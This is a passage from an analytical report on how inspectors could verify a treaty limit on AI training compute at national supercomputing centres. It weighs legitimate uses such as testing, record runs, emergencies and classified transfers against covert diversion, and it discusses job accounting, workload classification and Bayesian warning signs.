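China is one of several countries that use supercomputers for secret military work. The Entity List is an American judgement about foreign organisations, so an American centre could do the same work and never appear on it. The United States, Britain and France all simulate nuclear weapons on supercomputers. The main difference is that they have separate machines for this, such as El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The public knows that these machines exist and roughly what they are for, but not the details of the calculations.

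Oak Ridge may be a closer comparison. In 2012 the journalist James Bamford reported in Wired that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had been developing a secret supercomputer there, in a different building from the laboratory's open machine. If Bamford was right, the American government built a separate supercomputer for its secret work even though it already had a large open one on the same site.

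Using a separate machine makes sense for ordinary secret work because it keeps foreign researchers away from classified data, and an agency that owns one doesn't have to compete for time. A government planning an illegal training run would have the same reasons to use a separate machine if it could build one. It would be more likely to divert a shared machine if it was short of chips or time, or if inspectors were watching for new construction.

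American and European centres also accept some confidential work on their shared machines. INCITE, for example, accepts it from paying companies. A defence project could use a small confidential award, and outsiders would have little chance of finding it. So the lack of well-known Western examples is weak evidence that no such projects exist.

### Cases that nobody found

All of these examples are known because somebody detected them, confessed to them, leaked them or accused someone else. The number of hidden cases can't be worked out from the number of known ones. Ten known cases would mean about twenty in total if centres discover half of all misuse, but about five hundred if they discover one case in fifty.

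The known cases are also unrepresentative. Cryptocurrency miners are easier to detect because they have to communicate with outside computers, and anyone who finds them has a reason to report them because they work without permission. Government-approved work has neither weakness, so a larger share of it has probably stayed hidden. The same bias affected Grimes's estimates of how long secrets last.

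The bias should be smaller for a project that took up most of an open machine. If Frontier had been unavailable to most of its users for three months, hundreds of scientists would have known, and some would surely have mentioned it in public. The lack of such reports is fairly good evidence that this hasn't happened there. It is much weaker evidence about Chinese centres, because their customers can more easily go elsewhere.

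But even a perfect record of the past would have limited relevance to an AI treaty. No international cap on training has ever existed, so no government has had a reason to hide a training run from a treaty inspector. A government that wanted most of its own supercomputer for an AI project could take it openly and, at worst, annoy the scientists who use it.

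## Which legitimate uses already look like a diversion?

Honest centres often do things that resemble a diversion. They keep new machines closed to ordinary users for months, let one project use nearly every node, give priority to emergencies and move whole machines to classified networks. They also award large amounts of computing time to teams that train AI models. A verifier who treated all of this as suspicious would raise so many false alarms that people would ignore a real one, so the most useful warning signs are those that honest centres rarely produce.

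### New machines and old ones

Frontier had few ordinary users for its first eleven months. It set a world speed record in May 2022 and opened to full operations in April 2023, with more than 1,200 users, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Exascale blastoff*. Between those dates, staff and suppliers worked with eight research teams to test the machine and fix its software. That period was more than three times as long as a 90-day training run, and such a run would have displaced few computing jobs from people outside the group.

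The opening was also late. In a statement in insideHPC's *Oak Ridge* (2022), the laboratory promised that the first INCITE users would be on the machine on January 1, 2023. Full operations began about three months later, so an innocent delay lasted roughly as long as the hypothetical secret run.

The testing was public knowledge. For example, insideHPC's *Frontier supercomputer* (2023) reports that a team simulating nuclear reactors had used 8,192 of Frontier's 9,472 nodes (86%) before general access began.

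Aurora took even longer to open, about nineteen months. Installers fitted its last nodes in June 2023, and Argonne released it to researchers in January 2025. According to insideHPC's *Argonne Releases Aurora Exascale Supercomputer to Researchers*, teams ran their programs on Aurora during installation, and an Argonne-led group used it to train AI models for protein design before it opened. The protein design work is a public example of AI training on a national machine that ordinary users couldn't yet access.

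A new machine may also run irregularly after it opens. The *2024 OLCF Operational Assessment Report*, from the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, gives 80% as the target for a large machine's overall availability in its first full year, so a machine could be out of service for 73 days that year and still meet the target. Frontier's overall availability was 97.6% in 2023, but an outage interrupted it every 17 days on average, compared with every 28 days in 2024.

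The usual division of time between INCITE, ALCC and the director returned only in 2024. Before that, the Exascale Computing Project, a federal programme that prepared software for these machines, also had time on Frontier. So a verifier might have no normal year to compare with until a machine's second year of service.

A similar gap occurs at the end of a machine's life. Oak Ridge had planned to retire Summit in 2023, so neither INCITE nor ALCC offered time on it for 2024. When the centre decided to keep Summit for another year, it created a programme called SummitPLUS, which gave time to 108 of the 169 projects that applied. Without that programme, the machine could have kept running with hardly any outside researchers entitled to use it. An agreement should therefore require a centre to show that a retired machine is no longer computing.

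### Record runs

Once a machine is open, a single project can still fill it for a few days. In November 2024, an Argonne-led team used Frontier to simulate the universe with four trillion particles. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Simulating the cosmos* describes the simulation, Frontier-E, as using 9,000 nodes for a week of machine time. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (2026) gives a total of 1.8 million node-hours, or just over eight days on that many nodes. A 90-day run on 80% of Frontier would use nine times as much.

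Under a strict cap, however, even a week could matter. At the training efficiencies assumed earlier, 1.8 million node-hours would be enough for 2 to 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is above the draft treaty's ban. A verifier would want to know that the machine had really been simulating galaxies, and could examine the 12 petabytes of scientific data the team stored and the methods it explained in *Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale* (2025).

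Other record runs are much shorter. In 2024 Oak Ridge ran LINPACK, the speed test behind the Top500 ranking, on 9,604 nodes. It also ran a version that uses low-precision arithmetic, as AI training does. Someone who saw only a few minutes of chip activity might mistake the low-precision test for training, but such tests normally finish within hours.

Even a small award can cover a run on the whole machine. The two teams that won Gordon Bell prizes for work on Frontier in 2024 had discretionary time. The average discretionary award that year was about 28,800 node-hours, enough to fill the machine for three hours. A verifier who sees one project on nearly every node for an afternoon therefore has almost no evidence of a diversion.

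### Emergencies

Emergency projects last longer than record runs, but the known ones used much less of each machine. Japan opened part of Fugaku to COVID-19 research in April 2020, before suppliers had delivered all of its racks. *Supercomputer Fugaku available ahead of schedule* (Fujitsu, 2020) says this part was four to eight times as powerful as the K computer, Fugaku's predecessor. Data Center Dynamics put it at 89 petaflops that summer, about a fifth of the whole machine's measured speed at the time.

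The arrangement was public from the start. According to RIKEN's *2020-21 COVID-19 Projects*, it ended when full operations began in March 2021, and the projects continued with ordinary allocations. The emergency work lasted about eleven months and displaced no general users, because the machine had not yet opened to them.

American centres gave smaller shares of machines that were already in use. Berkeley Lab's *NERSC supports COVID-19 pandemic response* (2020) reports that NERSC had set aside 2.5 million node-hours on Cori, its main machine at the time, between April and early November. With about 12,000 nodes, Cori could have supplied some 60 million node-hours in that time, so the emergency share was around 4%. Other users might have waited slightly longer for their jobs, but they would have kept most of the machine.

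A government could declare another emergency and take much more computing time. The emergency would be a believable explanation for months of lost access, at least at first. But the COVID-19 precedent would make secrecy harder, because the American consortium that allocated computing time during the pandemic supported only open, publishable work, according to the National Science Foundation's *COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*.

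### Moves to classified networks

Transferring a whole machine to secret work is the legitimate use that most resembles a diversion. Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, opened in April 2024 and spent about a year on unclassified science. It then moved to a classified network, where it runs reasoning models from OpenAI. It has 2,560 Nvidia chips, the same type used in Alps and JUPITER, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025).

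The government announced Venado's move to a classified network, and Los Alamos National Laboratory says it had always planned the move. In the laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025), one of its directors says the move happened quickly because AI was advancing so fast. There is no sign that anyone has used Venado for a large secret training run. But at 30% efficiency, its Nvidia chips could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 15 days, and no unclassified users would be on the machine to notice.

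El Capitan in California went through a similar change. LeGendre and Bertsch (2025) write in *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* that administrators got access in June 2024 and that the first users worked on an unclassified network. According to Salem (2024), in *Wrap up*, officials told journalists in December that the machine would become classified in mid-March. *El Capitan Systems* (England, Tomaschke and Futral, 2025), a set of slides for a users' meeting on March 13, 2025, gave March 17 as the start of the move to classified use and September as the planned start of regular production. It also included a warning that one of the storage systems would start empty after the move.

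Both machines belong to the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, so the transfers were unsurprising. Frontier and Aurora belong to the Office of Science, and neither seems to have made such a move. If one did, the announcement would fully explain the computing time that outside researchers lost, and a verifier would learn from it exactly when those researchers could no longer see what was happening on the machine. An agreement could make any such transfer a trigger for closer inspection without assuming that the state had broken the rules.

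| Use | Share of the machine | Duration | Public notice | Loss it could explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing of Frontier before full operations | All | 11 months | Yes | Months, but only on a new machine |
| Testing of Aurora after installation | All | About 19 months | Yes | Months, but only on a new machine |
| Frontier-E simulation | About 95% | About 8 days of machine time | Yes, with a paper | About a week |
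| LINPACK speed test | Nearly all | Hours | Yes | Hours |
| COVID-19 work on Fugaku | About a fifth | 11 months | Yes | Months, but only part of the machine |
| COVID-19 work on Cori | About 4% | At least 7 months | Yes | Slightly longer queues |
| Venado's move to secret work | All | Apparently permanent | Yes | Any length of time |

Centres had good reason to publicise record runs and emergency research, so a centre that did not explain a long loss of user access would be unusual.

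### AI training as an ordinary award

Smaller training runs are much harder to pick out, because AI is now a normal reason to receive time on a national machine. Five of the ten INCITE awards that Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility highlighted for 2026 involve AI. A University of Michigan-led team received 1 million node-hours on Aurora to build foundation models for materials. A foundation model is a large AI model that people can adapt to many tasks. The award is about 2% of the node-hours Aurora can allocate in a year, and the same number of node-hours on Frontier would be enough to exceed the draft treaty's limit.

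A drug-discovery project received 1.3 million node-hours on Aurora, or about 2.5%. Its team plans to simulate how metal ions bind to RNA and then use the results to train a model called FeNNix-Bio. INCITE published a single figure for the whole project, so a reader can't tell how much of the time is for simulation and how much for training. The announcement also lists a project leader from Qubit Pharmaceuticals, while the fact sheet lists a different leader, from Sorbonne University. This is probably a change of leader or a clerical error, and a verifier would find many such mismatches at honest centres.

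A chemistry project on the same machine has 1.2 million node-hours to calculate how fast gases react. It is a simulation project, but its researchers hope the resulting database will help others develop AI models. An outsider who knew only the size of the two awards could not tell which team was training a neural network.

Some AI projects use several national machines. An Argonne-led team trained a language model on protein data using Frontier, as part of a system that also used Aurora, Alps, Leonardo and a machine belonging to Nvidia. A verifier who checked one centre at a time might see only part of such a project, though this team published its work and was a finalist for a Gordon Bell prize.

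European centres have also trained general language models in public:

| Model | Machine | GPUs used | Share of the machine's GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | Alps, Switzerland | Up to 4,096 | About 38% |
| EuroLLM, 9 billion | MareNostrum 5, Spain | 400 | About 9% |
| Poro, 34 billion | LUMI, Finland | 512 | About 4% |
| BLOOM, 176 billion | Jean Zay, France | 384 | 92% of a new section with 416 GPUs |

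Apertus is the closest of these in size to a diversion. Swiss researchers released it in September 2025 after training it on 15 trillion tokens. By the six-times rule, that took about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, six times the draft treaty's limit. At 30% efficiency, 4,096 of Alps's GPUs would need about 60 days. A national centre has therefore already openly given more than a third of its machine to one training run. The developers published the model and its training code, so a verifier can check far more than a job log.

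European AI competitions routinely support such projects. In 2024 four companies won a total of 8 million GPU-hours on LUMI and Leonardo to train language models. An equal share for each company would be 2 million GPU-hours, or 500,000 node-hours, which is about 2% of what LUMI's GPU section could supply in a year. The largest industrial award in the 2026 EuroHPC calls is 2.4 million GPU-hours, which on JUPITER's chips would provide about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If the draft treaty were in force, a company could break it with computing time won in an open competition.

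In the United States, some new public machines also have private partners. FedScoop describes two that AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise are helping bring to Oak Ridge. Under the plan the Department of Energy announced in October 2025, the companies contribute money and equipment and share the computing power with the government. The split doesn't seem to be public, but researchers would have no reason to think of the companies' share as theirs.

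### What does a centre know about its projects?

A centre learns a lot about each project, but mostly from the people who run it. Reviewers see only a plan, and the project's leader writes the progress reports. Oak Ridge measures each project's node-hours itself, mainly to check whether teams are using their time at the expected rate. A team that used its award at that rate for the wrong purpose would pass the check.

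Scientific liaisons can see more. One INCITE team told the centre that its liaison joined the team's weekly conference call, and other teams described help installing software and speeding up their programs. A liaison who works this closely with a team would find it odd if a supposed fusion project never ran a fusion code. But many projects need less help, and smaller awards may not have a liaison at all.

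A missing publication is weak evidence that a project was a diversion. Oak Ridge confirmed 581 papers from 2024 that had used its machines, fewer than the 639 projects it supported that year, so many projects must go a year without a paper. Some papers also take time to find. The centre first reported 495 publications for 2023, then raised the figure to 560 after further searches, and it keeps looking for five years after a project has used its machines. A verifier who waited that long for a missing paper would learn about a training run years too late.

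A published paper helps the verifier if it describes the work in enough detail to compare with the job log. For example, an AI team might report the number of parameters and tokens, which is enough to estimate the training FLOP. If that training would need only a tenth of the node-hours the team used, the verifier can ask what the rest were for. The explanation may be innocent, such as failed experiments or a large simulation that produced the training data.

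Confidential work leaves fewer of these clues. An export-control officer at Oak Ridge reviews the scope of every project and assigns it to one of three categories. The first is for open research with no proprietary data. The other two cover proprietary or sensitive work, and the strictest allows health records and technology controlled by arms-export rules. Leaders of projects in these two categories must discuss the risks with a security officer before the centre gives them access, and the projects' data stay in separate protected areas.

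These rules stop outsiders from seeing sensitive data and aren't meant to prove what a program computes. But the centre publishes lists of its discretionary projects, including those in a more protected part of Frontier. The 2024 list for the protected part takes up less than a page, while the list for the rest of the machine runs to about fourteen. Sudden growth in the protected list, or in the node-hours its projects use, would be worth asking about even if the individual projects stayed confidential.

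Oak Ridge has also developed a tool that lets security engineers spot-check its storage for malicious software and unwanted material in AI datasets. The centre also plans to scan language models that users bring in. The tool is for security, not arms control, but it shows that a centre can inspect AI files without halting scientific work. A verifier would still need to know that the inspectors were free to report what they found.

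### Checking what the chips computed

A verifier who needs more than a project's description has to examine the computation itself, and much of the computation on a national supercomputer isn't AI. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to handle non-AI work on AI chips, some of which would suit a scientific centre better than others.

A centre could move conventional simulations to ordinary processors, leaving the AI chips for jobs that the verifier can check. This might be possible for some users of LUMI, which has a separate section without GPUs. It wouldn't work for most users of Frontier, which gets nearly all of its speed from its accelerators. Scientists could also replace the simulations with neural networks, so that the verifier could treat the work as AI. Some weather and chemistry groups are already moving in this direction, but they often still need conventional simulations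 to produce the training data.

The verifier could instead develop a test for a particular kind of simulation, such as rerunning a small part of it and comparing the results. This should work well for programs that many groups use. A centre with hundreds of projects will also have unusual programs that only their authors fully understand, and designing a test for each would take a lot of work.

Another option is workload classification, which sorts jobs by type using their code or measurements of the chips. In training, the chips usually repeat one cycle many thousands of times, processing some data, exchanging results and adjusting the model. This tends to produce a regular pattern in power use and network traffic. But a physics simulation that moves forward in equal time steps can be regular too, so the verifier would need to compare the job with known examples of training and of such simulations.

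Even a good classifier would wrongly flag some ordinary projects. If it flagged 5% of 600, the verifier would have 30 false alarms to investigate in a year. That might be manageable with the centre's help, since most teams could explain their work in an afternoon. The harder problem is that even a correct label gives the verifier little information. The classifier would correctly label the materials project on Aurora "AI training", but the verifier still wouldn't know how large the model was or whether the run had passed the limit.

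For that, the verifier can use compute accounting, this time to check one project's declared work against its chip-hours. In one version that Baker and colleagues describe, the calculation is:

chip-hours accounted for = declared training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × training efficiency)

Suppose a project on Frontier used 1 million node-hours, or 4 million accelerator-hours, and declared a training run of 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. At 35% efficiency, the run should have needed about 1.04 million accelerator-hours, or 259,000 node-hours. The other 741,000 node-hours would need an explanation, because they would be enough for a second run of about 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at the same efficiency.

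There might be nothing wrong. If the team's software reached only 15% efficiency, the declared run would have taken 604,000 node-hours, and ordinary tests and failures could account for much of the rest. Baker and colleagues note that the utilisation of an AI chip can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work and how well the software is written. They suggest that the verifier could help honest operators reach the assumed efficiency. That could be a lot of work at a university centre with hundreds of inexperienced users.

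Power measurements could narrow the range. The verifier would multiply the chips' power draw at each moment by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy, then add up the results over the whole run. But the number of operations per unit of energy depends on the type of calculation. Chips can perform many more low-precision operations than high-precision ones with the same amount of electricity, so the same reading could fit a large training run or a modest physics simulation. The verifier would have to know what kind of job it was for the total to be of much use.

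The verifier could also check whether the job's pattern of power use and data traffic matches what the declared program should produce. Measuring individual chips would be more accurate than using one meter for the whole building, but it might require changes to thousands of servers. Baker and colleagues say methods based on sensors and chip features still need substantial research before states could rely on them against a determined government.

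If a team plans to publish its model and code, an inspector can rerun part of the training without special precautions. For a confidential project, the parties would need a protected computer that can run the checks without revealing the model or data. Access to the real files is probably more useful to an inspector than a very precise power meter, at least on a machine where most of the work is public.

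### A whole machine or a single award

How much a warning sign should change a verifier's mind depends on how often honest centres produce it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, expresses this as:

odds after the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign during a diversion ÷ chance of the sign at an honest centre)

Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a state is diverting a particular machine this year, then learns that one project used nearly every node for a day. Large machines host such runs every year, so the verifier would be about as likely to see one whether or not the state was diverting the machine, and the estimate stays at about 1 in 1,000.

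Suppose that an established open machine has lost 80% of its nodes for 90 days and the centre has given no public reason. If honest centres did this once in 500 machine-years and every large diversion produced the same sign, the probability of a diversion would rise to about 1 in 3. The starting probability and the honest rate are both invented, and the honest rate could be far off because there seems to be no honest case to count. But the verifier would still have good grounds to demand an explanation, even without knowing anything about the software on those nodes.

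Finding a project that trains an AI model with a million node-hours would barely change the suspicion of diversion, because Aurora has several legitimate projects like this in a single year. Other users lose nothing to such a project, so a verifier has to look inside individual projects, including some that aren't described as AI.

Inspecting individual projects could be practical. Of the 51 INCITE projects on Frontier in 2026, at least 26 had enough node-hours for a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If one of those 26 were a cover for secret training and inspectors examined ten of them at random, they would have a 38% chance of picking it. To recognise it, they would also need the code, the model files and time with the team.
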